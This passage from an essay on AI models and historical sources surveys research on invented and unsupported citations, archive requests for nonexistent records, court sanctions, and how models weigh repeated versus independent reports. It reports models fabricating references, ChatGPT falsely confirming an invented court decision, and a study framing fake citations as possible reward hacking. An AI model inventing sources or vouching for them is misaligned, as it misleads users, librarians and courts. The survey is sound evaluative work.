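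Something similar may have happened with Setsuko's diary, since Saipan is a familiar name, even if hers is not. But the Anthropic study covered one small model, and nobody has traced what happened inside Gemini or ChatGPT when Sand asked his question.

The wording of a request also affects how often models invent sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, medicine and science to models that had only learned to predict text and to models that had then been trained as assistants. Asking for citations raised the rate of invention by 47.8 percentage points more in the assistants than in the text predictors. A control prompt that asked only for a longer answer had a much weaker effect. Similarly, when Naser's study presented the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal one.

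Naboulsi suspected that training rewards answers that look well sourced because the people or programs grading them seldom check the sources. Grading that favours a confident guess over "I don't know" would have a similar effect. The experiment doesn't prove this suspicion, since an assistant trained to follow instructions may give five references simply because someone asked for five. Naboulsi had also predicted that the later training would increase invention most where the incentive to invent was strongest, but it did not.

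Either way, asking for sources is a natural request for a historian to make, but it is also the one most likely to produce invented sources when the model has no documents to consult.

### Requests for records that do not exist

Archivists and librarians now receive requests for sources that chatbots have invented. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which keeps one of the world's most used research archives, warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms. Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* (*Scientific American*, December 2025), names two of the imaginary resources, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

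The notice adds that if nobody can find a reference, this doesn't mean the Red Cross is withholding information. This is a sensible thing to tell people looking for records of war and captivity, who may suspect the worst when an archivist finds nothing. The notice goes too far when it says that these tools always produce an answer. Sand got a reply from DeepSeek admitting ignorance, and one model in the study by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8, declined 52.1% of the time.

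*The Case of the Phantom Article* (2023), published by the Library of Virginia, describes how a reference librarian there recognised ChatGPT's work in a request within six months of the program's launch. By late 2025 the library estimated that ChatGPT had written 15% of the reference questions it received by email. Only some of those questions contained invented citations, so the 15% measures how much people use chatbots to write to the library, not how often chatbots invent sources. In 2026 the library reported that the number of such questions was still rising, and that many were requests for historical documents it had never held.

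Sarah Falls, who runs the library's services for researchers, told Vergano that "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist" than to disprove a published work. A librarian can check a reference to a journal article by opening the cited volume. With a letter, the librarian has to consider whether it is in a box that nobody has catalogued item by item, has moved to another institution, or was cited incorrectly by the reader. Some readers then don't believe the librarian's answer, according to Gizmodo's *Librarians Aren't Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About*. The Library of Virginia planned to ask readers whether a source came from AI and to limit the time its staff spend on checking. In *AI for Archival Research?*, the Hagley archive in Delaware asks researchers to first search its databases for anything a chatbot suggests.

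### Courts, governments and universities

The first widely known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit against an airline. In 2023 the court sanctioned a New York lawyer for a brief that cited decisions invented by ChatGPT. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real and received false confirmation that it was. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) mentions the case as an early example of real harm.

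Asking the model was not a check, since the same weights produced both the case and the assurance that it was real. Even a fresh model with web access may not help much. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them real, and asked which were valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, while random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Guessing alone can't easily explain a score below chance, so there is reason for some caution about the exact figure, but the models were not reliable enough to use as a check.

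Later cases involved people with far more help available. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, cite news reports of three:

- In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in New York, admitted that AI had introduced errors into a court filing.
- A professor at the University of Hong Kong gave up a post as associate dean in December 2025 after a scandal over AI-generated references.
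- The Trump administration played down fake citations in a prominent government report on children's health. One epidemiologist said she had not written the paper that the report attributed to her, while the White House spoke of formatting issues.

The children's health report shows why an invented reference is more serious than a garbled one. An editor can correct a garbled reference to a real study, but a claim that rests on an invented study has no evidence.

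### How often models invent references

Researchers have audited dozens of models in 2026, and the rates of invented sources they report range from nearly zero to nearly 100%. Most of the difference comes from the task and the material the models were given.

Xu and colleagues asked language models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science. Naser did much the same in four fields, from structural engineering to biomedicine. Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. In 50 of those passages the published reference was itself invented, so there was no correct answer. A model could still score by naming any real paper, whether or not it supported the passage.

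Other audits tested models that had access to sources. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) showed models a set of papers and had them choose which to cite. Rao and colleagues collected the web links from answers by models that could search.

| Audit | Task | Sources available | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | List references in computer science | None, or web search | 14–95% |
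| Naser | List references in four fields | None | 11–57% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Supply one missing biomedical reference | None | 10–98% |
| Rao and colleagues | Answer research questions with web links | Web search | 3–13% of links |
| *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* | Choose citations from papers shown | The papers themselves | 0–1.1% |

Newer models invent fewer references when working from memory, but still too many to rely on. In Topaz and colleagues' test, the 26 models overall gave an invented reference in 55.4% of their answers. The five first released in 2026 did so in 35.3% of theirs, and got every detail right in 31.8%.

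Claude Opus 4.8, the model that declined about half the requests, had the lowest rate in that test, 10.2%. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of the references. A historian would surely still prefer it to Ministral 3B, which invented 98.4%. For Opus, the 10.2% measures how often a request ends in an invented reference, while the 21.3% indicates how far to trust a reference it does provide.

All these audits also count a few real references as invented, because a search can miss a title that exists. Naser had a second model search the web for 75 references that his own check had classed as invented, and eight turned out to be real. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) examined a sample of titles given by GPT-5.1 that matched nothing in a large database. It found that 79% were garbled or invented, and the rest were real titles that the database search had missed.

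Web search helps, but not reliably. Xu and colleagues found that turning it on made no consistent difference. Rao and colleagues counted a cited link as invented if it was dead and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had never saved a copy. Some real pages will have disappeared before the Archive saved them, so a few of the links counted as invented may have been real.

Research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that made a single search. The 10.7% is an average of only two agents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent invented 13.3% of its links, and OpenAI's invented 3.5%. Most of the OpenAI agent's dead links had once led to real pages, as one would expect if it was citing pages it had found. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool to check links before answering, the share of broken links fell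 below 1%. A smaller model with the same tool kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

When models can search the web, they garble real references more often than they invent them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, named 931 real papers by title and author and asked three models with web search for the full reference. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, which suggests the models still relied on memory when they could have searched. After the models revised their entries against publishers' records, 78.3% were correct in every field.

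### How many reach print

Before a paper is published, people remove some of the sources that models invent. To find out how many remain, Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv and bioRxiv, where scientists post work before peer review; SSRN, a similar site for the social sciences, law and the humanities; and PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical articles.

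Zhao and colleagues couldn't inspect each missing title by hand, and authors and databases made mistakes long before ChatGPT, so they used the earlier mistakes as a baseline. A program looked up every title in two large databases, removed items that did not look academic, corrected misread titles and searched for the rest in Google Scholar. A small share always failed to match. That share was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose, and the researchers attribute the increase to language models. If 15 references in every thousand had failed before and 19 failed now, they would count four as invented, without claiming to know which four.

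By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimate from these rates that there were 146,932 invented references in the four collections in 2025. Their data stop in August, so they assume that the trend continued for the rest of the year.

The method works only if other causes of failure stayed constant. If authors had begun to cite more material that databases cover badly, the excess would have grown even if no references were invented. But invented references were also more common in papers whose style suggested AI writing and in the fields that used AI most, which is hard to explain unless AI was inventing them. The count leaves out references with a real title and false details, so it may well be too low.

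In a stricter count, Xu and colleagues used a program to check 2.2 million references from leading AI and computer security conferences, then had 16 assistants check the 2,530 suspicious ones by hand. They confirmed 739 as invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and the rest garbled. That is about 0.03% of the references, roughly a tenth of the excess on arXiv. The conferences are selective and most of their papers predate the steepest rise, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is large and the true level remains uncertain. Both studies show that invalid references are becoming more common. The share of conference papers with at least one was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years.

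Editors and moderators stop few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't set out to check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there in the published versions. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. Penalties have become heavier since Zhao's data ended. The reading list of *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) includes a *Nature* report on an arXiv ban for researchers who use invented references, and a statement by the Association for Computational Linguistics on rejecting such papers without review.

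Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, so the invented ones are easy to overlook. But in an earlier audit, Topaz and colleagues found a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were false.

Invented references also favour famous people, much as the imaginary diaries did in Sand's test. When an invented reference named a real scientist, that person had on average 68.8% more publications than scientists named in comparable real references. Some inventions are also beginning to look established, because Google Scholar lists works it knows only from other papers' references. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries with no real publication behind them. Their check accepts a title if several papers have cited it, so their count leaves out inventions that have spread widely enough.

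### Archival references

Nearly all these audits check titles against indexes of published work, which don't list unpublished letters held in archives. Zhao and colleagues removed references that did not look academic before counting, and Xu and colleagues set aside 490 suspicious references for the same reason. Most of those were probably websites and reports, but a reference to an unpublished letter or a file in a state archive would probably have been excluded too.

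So the published rates are of little use for judging how often models invent the references that matter most to historians, which are those to archival documents. A made-up journal article is a nuisance that anyone with a library card can expose. A made-up letter in a real archive can do more harm, because it can supply a motive or a date that no other source gives, and exposing it may require a trip to the archive. The mechanism suggests that models should be least reliable on such documents, because a manuscript cited by only two people leaves almost no trace in their training data.

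An archive could measure how often models invent sources by using a collection catalogued down to the individual letter. It would ask several models for documents from that collection on a series of topics. Staff would then look up every reference, including those that give a correct box number but cite a letter that isn't in the box.

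## Real sources that do not support the claim

Suppose an archive's staff look up a letter that a model cited and find it in the right box. Somebody still has to read the letter to check that it supports the model's claim. A source supports a claim if a careful reader would accept the claim based on the cited passage. A reference to a real source that does not support the claim is an unsupported citation.

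Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. If a merchant lied in a letter, the letter still supports a model's accurate report of what he wrote. A claim can also be true even if the cited page never mentions it, but then the citation gives the reader no reason to believe it.

Take the claim that a bad harvest doubled the price of rye in a small Baltic port in 1694, cited to a merchant's letter of that year. The citation can fail in four ways:

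- The letter is silent on the point. It deals with timber and never mentions rye. (The citation of the *Acts of Sylvester* for the Donation of Constantine failed like this.)
- The letter says something weaker, perhaps that rye has become dear, with no figure and no cause.
- The letter says the opposite, that rye has not been so cheap for years.
- The passage comes from a different edition or author. The words about rye are there, but an editor wrote them in an introduction two centuries later.

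Anyone who compares only the words will miss the last failure, because the words match.

### Why retrieval leaves the problem in place

Retrieval reduces invented sources because the search returns pages that exist, and the model can copy its links from the results. But the model's weights still influence the sentence in front of the link. If a page mentions high rye prices, and the model has learned to associate them with failed harvests, it may add a failed harvest to the sentence even if the page doesn't mention one. The model may also combine information from two pages and cite only one.

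Sometimes an answer cites the wrong page for a claim, but another page cited in the same answer supports it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found this for a substantial fraction of claims. A patient reader can correct such errors by checking the other citations. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to correct them automatically in summaries of scientific literature. They found that most claims with a genuinely bad citation had no support in any of the passages the model had been given.

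A system might also write its answer first and then look for pages to match. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Does the Citation Matter?*, a study of AI Overviews, the summaries Google's Gemini writes above search results. They graded overviews on health questions against marking schemes written by physicians. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39.2%. Scores were also unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the overview. They can't tell whether Google adds the citations afterwards or Gemini mostly relies on its weights. In *Characterizing Web Search*, however, claims with no support in any retrieved page were less factual than the rest.

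Unsupported citations are also harder to catch than invented ones. Searching for an invented article's title exposes it, but an unsupported citation links to a real page, usually about the right subject. In summer 2025, staff at Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, spent a month checking 178 of its participants' articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that they expected fake sources but found them in only 7% of the articles. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that a plausible sentence cited a real and relevant source that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

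Most of the text Wiki Education removed had looked acceptable on a quick reading. The staff don't report the same check on unflagged articles, so we can't tell how well students' own prose would have done. By the update six months later, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), they were asking participants whose live text the detector flagged to quote the paragraph behind each claim, which is a good test for any citation.

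### Waddington's sessions

The sessions that Waddington described for the Royal Historical Society in November 2026 show some of these failures in historical work. She wanted the exact publication date of *Der Giftpilz*, because where it falls among the events of 1938 affects how historians read it. ChatGPT told her that Julius Streicher had written the book, but he was the publisher of a book by Ernst Hiemer. This is the simplest form of the fourth failure, in which a real work is attributed to the wrong person.

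ChatGPT corrected itself when she objected. It later denied that Goebbels had mentioned the book, but his diary shows that he had. This denial is the third failure, although ChatGPT cited nothing for it.

In another session, ChatGPT offered her a link to what it called a scholarly resource. The link led to the right book on the Internet Archive, but in a neo-Nazi edition whose preface honoured the publisher as a martyr. This is a worse example of the fourth failure. The edition would be a useful primary source for a study of neo-Nazi publishing, but a student who trusted ChatGPT's description might have quoted the preface as scholarship.

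Gemini's attribution of a passage from *Mein Kampf* to Liddell Hart is also an example of the fourth failure. An essay that relied on this attribution would have used Hitler's words as evidence of British military thought.

Audits find sources that don't address the claim more often than sources that contradict it, but none of these cases shows a source that doesn't address the claim or supports only a weaker one. Such errors are dull and slow to find, so they seldom make good anecdotes. Waddington's examples also can't show how often errors occur, because they are one historian's documented cases, chosen because they went wrong. She has used these tools for two and a half years and credits them with leading her to Japanese foreign ministry records she had not known about.

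### Two audits of Google's overviews

None of the large audits of how often cited sources fail to support a claim is about history, so we have to rely on audits of general web search. Two audits of Google's AI Overviews in 2026 produced very different results.

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April, about half of them on sport. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of the searches. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compared each claim with the pages cited anywhere in the same overview.

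The cited pages clearly supported 84.6% of the claims in the overviews. They did not address 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on another 1.4%. According to one overview, the ticket seller AXS had tickets for the Coachella festival, but no cited page mentioned AXS. Another described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but its sources described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

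The remaining 4.4% had only vague support. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery count these facts as supported and report that 11.0% were unsupported. A careful reader would probably reject many of the vaguely supported facts, and rejecting all of them would raise the figure to 15.4%. The checking model's verdicts matched those of human annotators in 98 of 100 sampled cases. But its input included no pages from YouTube, Facebook or Instagram, which are among the sites Google cites most, so those pages may have supported some of the facts it marked as missing.

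Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026, many of them long and detailed. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations. One AI overview contained an instruction for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, but the instruction appeared on none of the cited pages. Of all the statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

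Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that 11% of claims were unsupported, while Agnoli and colleagues found about 43%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their questions were harder and their checking program was different. Difficulty can't explain much of the gap, because in their own uncorrected results support fell only from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex. The method of checking probably matters more. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery generously accepted support from any page in the overview. Agnoli and colleagues used a program that was stricter than human checkers and corrected for this with a sample of only 100 statements, so the true figure for support could be anywhere from 45.3% to 68.6%.

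Newer models aren't necessarily better at citing pages that support their answers. The technology news site The Decoder reports a test by Oumi, whose program Agnoli and colleagues used. In the test, Google's overviews became more accurate when Gemini 3 replaced Gemini 2, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Because Oumi's program is so strict, I trust the rise more than either percentage.

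### Research agents

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions that required several sources. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims.

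More searching made the citations less reliable. Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two of the models could make. With a limit of two calls, the cited sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, those figures fell to 17% and 58%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, which is plausible, since a model with more pages has more chances to mix them up. But longer research may also produce more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

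Their scoring was strict. A claim failed if the judge, another language model, was uncertain about it. A citation at the end of a passage also counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, even if it was there to support only the last sentence. Rao and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, from 2025, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from that benchmark, so different questions can't fully explain their lower scores.

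### The checkers disagree

Nearly all these figures depend on a program's judgement of what counts as support. Goo and colleagues ran five such programs on the same cited answers, and the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the program.

They also tried the programs on examples already labelled by people. The strictest program recognised only 25% of the claims that had support, so it raised many false alarms. The most lenient recognised 90% of them but also passed 46% of the claims without support. When three of the programs were compared in pairs, one accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that the other flagged. Goo and colleagues add that showing a checker only the opening of a cited passage inflates the rate of claims judged unsupported severalfold.

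*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) audited Reddit Answers, which summarises discussions on the forum site Reddit. One checker found no support for 28.8% of 2,000 claims, and another found none for 11.0%. Only 8.7% were judged unsupported by both. Both found more unsupported claims in finance than in any other subject, so comparisons between subjects may be more reliable than the rates themselves.

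Programs are even worse at identifying which failure has occurred. For *GANDR* (2026), a study of legal answers, two annotators with legal training labelled 148 claims without seeing the program's verdicts. The program flagged 87.5% of the claims that the annotators would have questioned, but chose the same label as them only 45.8% of the time. It did worst with "miscited", the label closest to the fourth failure. The annotators agreed with 15 of its 35 "miscited" verdicts. A program like this might well have missed the neo-Nazi edition that Waddington found.

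### How often people misquote their sources

Human scholars also cite sources that don't support their claims. Researchers call these quotation errors, even when the author paraphrased the source. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations in medical writing and estimated that 16.9% were wrong.

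About half of the errors were serious, so the rate of serious errors was 8.0%. In one, an author supported a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, with sources that never mentioned the condition. One minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

The same two researchers had put the total at 25.4% in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015). The later figure is lower mostly because of a change in counting. If a set of papers lists 100 references, cites them 150 times in all and makes 25 mistakes, the error rate is 25% per reference but about 17% per citation. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, argued for counting per citation. When Baethge and Jergas recounted their original 28 studies in a similar way, they got 17.0%. They found no improvement in accuracy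 since the 1980s.

Times Higher Education's *Quarter of citations in top journals ‘wrong or misleading’* (2020) reports a study of some 250 citations in *Science*, *Nature* and three other leading science journals. The study found that 25% of the citations did not support the author's point.

| Study | Claims checked | Checked by | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | Single facts in Google's overviews | Language model | 11.0% |
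| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements in health overviews | Program, corrected | 43.3% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Claims in reports by eleven leading models | Language model | 23–61% |
| Goo and colleagues | Cited sentences in scientific summaries | Five programs | 3–18% |
| Baethge and Jergas | Quotations in medical writing by people | People | 16.9% |

The human figure falls in the middle of the range for models, and the material differs too much for these studies to show whether models cite better or worse than people. A trending search about sport often has a simple answer that many pages repeat, while a medical author cites specialised research for a particular finding. The quotations in the human studies date from 1984 to 2022, so chatbots can hardly have affected them. Individual studies vary so widely that Baethge and Jergas would expect a new one to find a figure anywhere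 from 5% to 46%. The figure for medicine may also not apply well to historians' footnotes, which often cite documents that few readers will see.

The two kinds of study also define an error differently. Many of the human studies count it as an error to cite a review article for a finding that the review took from another paper. These secondary quotations made up 5.3% of the total. The audits of models have no comparable category, and they count a page that repeats a claim from elsewhere as full support.

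## Whether sources agree independently

A page that repeats a claim from another page can support a citation, but it doesn't give readers a second reason to believe the claim. Historians want corroboration, which is support from a second, independent source. Two sources are independent if neither took the claim from the other and they did not both take it from a third.

Suppose ten newspapers report that soldiers in Paris fired on a crowd without warning, and all ten took the story from one correspondent. If he was lying or mistaken, all ten are wrong. Historians count the ten reports as one because only he claims to have seen what happened.

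### What a second report is worth

A short calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose a historian thinks there is a 20% chance that the soldiers fired without warning, which is odds of one to four. She then reads in a London newspaper that they did. If such a report is four times as likely to appear when the story is true as when it is false, she multiplies the odds by four, which makes them even, or 50%. If a Hamburg newspaper with its own correspondent in Paris reports the same thing, she multiplies by four again and gets four to one, or 80%.

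Suppose the Hamburg editor just translated the London article. He would have done so whether the story was true or false, so his report multiplies the odds by one and leaves her probability at 50%. Ten independent reports would raise the odds to more than 260,000 to one, but one report and nine translations of it would leave her probability at 50%.

Independent witnesses to a real event will naturally agree about it. The historian has to ask whether the witnesses would have had a shared reason to agree if the event had never happened. Copying is the usual reason, but two witnesses can also share a prejudice or arrange to tell the same lie.

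Sources can also be partly dependent. Three travellers may have heard about the shooting from the same officer and each remembered his account imperfectly. If their versions match, probably none of them garbled it, so together they are stronger evidence than one report but weaker than three independent ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated this for invented cases in which each report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 1.3 if it is 0.6, and one if they are exact copies.

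So the rule that copies count as one is exact only for pure copies. Shao and colleagues tested a version of this rule by telling four models to count only the earliest report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost perfectly in all 744 cases where reports from the same source had independent errors, and their answers got worse. Their mean squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044, which is almost exactly the error that the rule itself introduces, so both models must have been very nearly right without it. The prompt told them how reliable and how dependent the reports were, so they only had to do the calculation.

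### How historians detect copying

Historians are seldom told who copied whom, so they look for signs of copying. Shared mistakes are the best evidence, for newspapers as for the scribes Langlois and Seignobos describe. If the London and Hamburg papers both name a colonel who never existed, one of them probably copied the other or both used the same source. Agreement that it rained that day is weaker evidence of copying, since both papers may simply be right.

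Shared wording is also good evidence of copying, especially an odd phrase or the same details in the same order, but a translator or a careful plagiarist can remove it. Historians also look at how the news travelled. The Hamburg story may have appeared just after the London papers arrived by sea, or the editor may have named his source. Sand traced Setsuko's diary in this way, through a Japanese newspaper to one American magazine. The diary, the newspaper and the magazine therefore count as only one witness to the deaths on Saipan.

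Muslim scholars developed a discipline for studying how the sayings of Muhammad were transmitted. They recorded the chain of narrators behind each saying and graded the narrators. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) adapts their method to AI systems that pass claims to one another. The adapted method raises the grade of a weakly supported claim if an independent chain also supports it, but not if the two chains share an earlier source. In the paper's hardest test, two chains counted as independent if they had different authors and publishers. Historians would want more evidence of independence, since two authors can easily rely on the same book.

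### Recognising the better source and using it

A model may be able to identify the more reliable source without that affecting its answer. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested the two separately in *What Counts as Evidence?*, using 500 invented scenarios and 13 models.

In one scenario, a trusted record shows which of two cabinets a binder was in at 10:00. Later, two observers disagree about where it is. The model is also told that, in eight earlier cases that somebody checked, one observer was right seven times and the other four times, which is no better than tossing a coin.

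In separate conversations, the model has to say which observer has the better record and which cabinet the evidence favours. Zhang and colleagues then swap the two records and change nothing else. A model that relies on the records should then choose the other cabinet. The history score measures how much the swap changes how often the model picks a given answer, in percentage points. A score of 0 means the swap made no difference overall, and 100 means the model changed its answer every time.

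The independence score comes from a different test, in which the two observers have equally good or equally poor records. The score measures how much the model's choices change when the later reports rest on two original observations instead of one. A third test makes a similar comparison using two messengers, who either pass on the same observation or each pass on a different one.

These are some of the results from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

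| Model | Recognises the better record | History score | Independence score | Messenger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 58.7 |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.4 both identified the better observer every time. GPT-6 Sol then always followed the record and seems to have ignored whether the sources were independent, while GPT-5.4 appears to have done nearly the reverse.

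GPT-6 Sol's result of 0.7 points is probably less damning than it looks. In the same test, giving both observers good records instead of poor ones changed its choices by 94.3 points, which left almost no room for anything else to affect them. It is reasonable to choose this way. Observers who are right half the time provide no evidence, however many there are. If one good observer is enough to settle the choice, a second can only make the model more confident, which a choice between two cabinets can't show. A historian whose confidence rose from 80% to 94% would still give the same answer. In the messenger test, where other factors had more room to affect the choice, independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points.

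GPT-5.4's 6.3-point change is harder to justify, because the two reports in that test were equally clear and rested on separate observations, so the sources' records were the obvious reason to prefer one. GPT-5.4 could identify which source had the better record, but it mostly gave the same answer when the records were swapped. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model from Alibaba, did worse. Swapping the records changed its choices by only 0.7 points, while changing the order of the paragraphs changed them by 43.7.

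The messenger test gives a more encouraging result. All eleven models with a reported score responded in the right direction to a second observation, though the scores ranged from 4.6 to 75.0. A second messenger with the same observation changed GPT-5.4's choices by only 1.3 points. One messenger saying the same thing twice should not change a model's choices at all, but it changed Claude Opus 4.7's by 17.3 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 23.0 in the opposite direction.

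### Giving the models a rule

Zhang and colleagues then tried to change how three Qwen models used the evidence. They restated the relevant facts in a paragraph just before the question, which raised Qwen3.5-27B's history score from 1.0 to 25.6 and Qwen3.6-27B's from 4.6 to 13.6. Irrelevant text of similar length did not raise the scores, so the paragraph's content mattered. Arranging the same facts by source made no clear further difference to the history scores.

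Adding a rule made the most difference. The rule was to consider each source's record, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened, and not to count repeated reports of the same evidence as corroboration. The history scores of the two larger models rose to about 65. The records still didn't affect the answers of the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, but its response to a second observation rose from 36.2 points to 58.2.

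With the facts restated, all three models responded less to a second observation than they had before, but the rule more than made up for this. The rule may have worked simply by revealing what the test was measuring, though history teachers also tell their students what to look for, and a user can paste such a rule into any request. The result doesn't show that a model would keep following the rule over a long piece of research.

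### Saying it twice

The clearest failures involve repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 older models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or event. They measured how attributing the tables to different sources changed the probability of each answer. Most of the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

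Repetition reversed that preference. Schuster and colleagues attributed one table to a government agency and the other to a social media user, then showed the user's table twice. This shifted the models' preference toward the user by an average of 30.0 points, enough for all 13 to favour the user. Two copies under two different users' names had a similar effect (33.9 points). But when both names appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still favoured the agency, so they were reacting to the repeated text and hardly at all to the second user.

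Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Retraining one small model to give the same answer with and without the extra copy and instructing it to consider the sources together reduced the effect by more than three-quarters.

Historians would not want the original ranking to be permanent either, because a government agency may be the best source for a date of birth and the worst for a shooting by its own soldiers. Schuster and colleagues accept that no ranking is right in every context.

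Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested repetition with news reports. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had nothing to go on except the reports, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share they accepted:

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one wire story | Three reports in different words |
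|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

A model that used the note correctly would treat three reprints as one report. The note had no significant effect on the two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim with a note, including true ones, although it had accepted 64% of the false claims based on a single report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as information about the number of sources.

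Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted every claim that appeared in three differently worded reports, though nothing in the prompt showed that the reports were independent. This is a serious weakness for historical work, because chroniclers and journalists often reword what they copy. When a note said that the three reports were rewrites of one story, the model accepted 36% of the claims.

### One dissenter against three

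Historians sometimes have to decide whether one source is right and the others wrong. Valla did this when he rejected a document that ten popes had cited. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested six models on a modern version of the problem, using invented messages between colleagues. Four sources estimate a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and the model has to give its own estimate.

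The models stayed close to the other three when the dissenter gave only a number, but moved most of the way towards the dissenter's figure when the dissenter added a plausible description of the method. Valid statistics increased the dissenter's influence further, and impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much as valid ones did.

In one example, three sources put the figure at around 82% and an analyst put it at 49%, plus or minus 0.03 points. A sample of about 2,400 customers should have a margin of error of around two points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the range was "suspiciously tight" but still decided to give the analyst significant weight. Every model identified the problem at least 95% of the time when it was shown the same kind of claim alone and asked to review the statistics. Langlois and Seignobos warned that exact detail sways readers without proving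 anything, and it swayed these models too.

The 74% covers three subjects, however, and in marketing the best model found the flaw in only 23% of reviews. The models may have believed the dissenter there because they didn't know enough to see the flaw. Asking the models to check the statistics helped at least Claude Opus 4.5 somewhat. It reduced its reliance on impossible figures by 0.24, on a scale where 1 means adopting the dissenter's estimate, and on valid ones by only 0.05. Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that the instruction produced only general scepticism does fit Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came to trust valid and impossible figures less by similar amounts.

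The messages also don't show whether the other three sources worked separately. If they had all read the same report, their agreement would be much weaker evidence, and a historian would ask about that before taking sides.

### Agreement with what the model already believes

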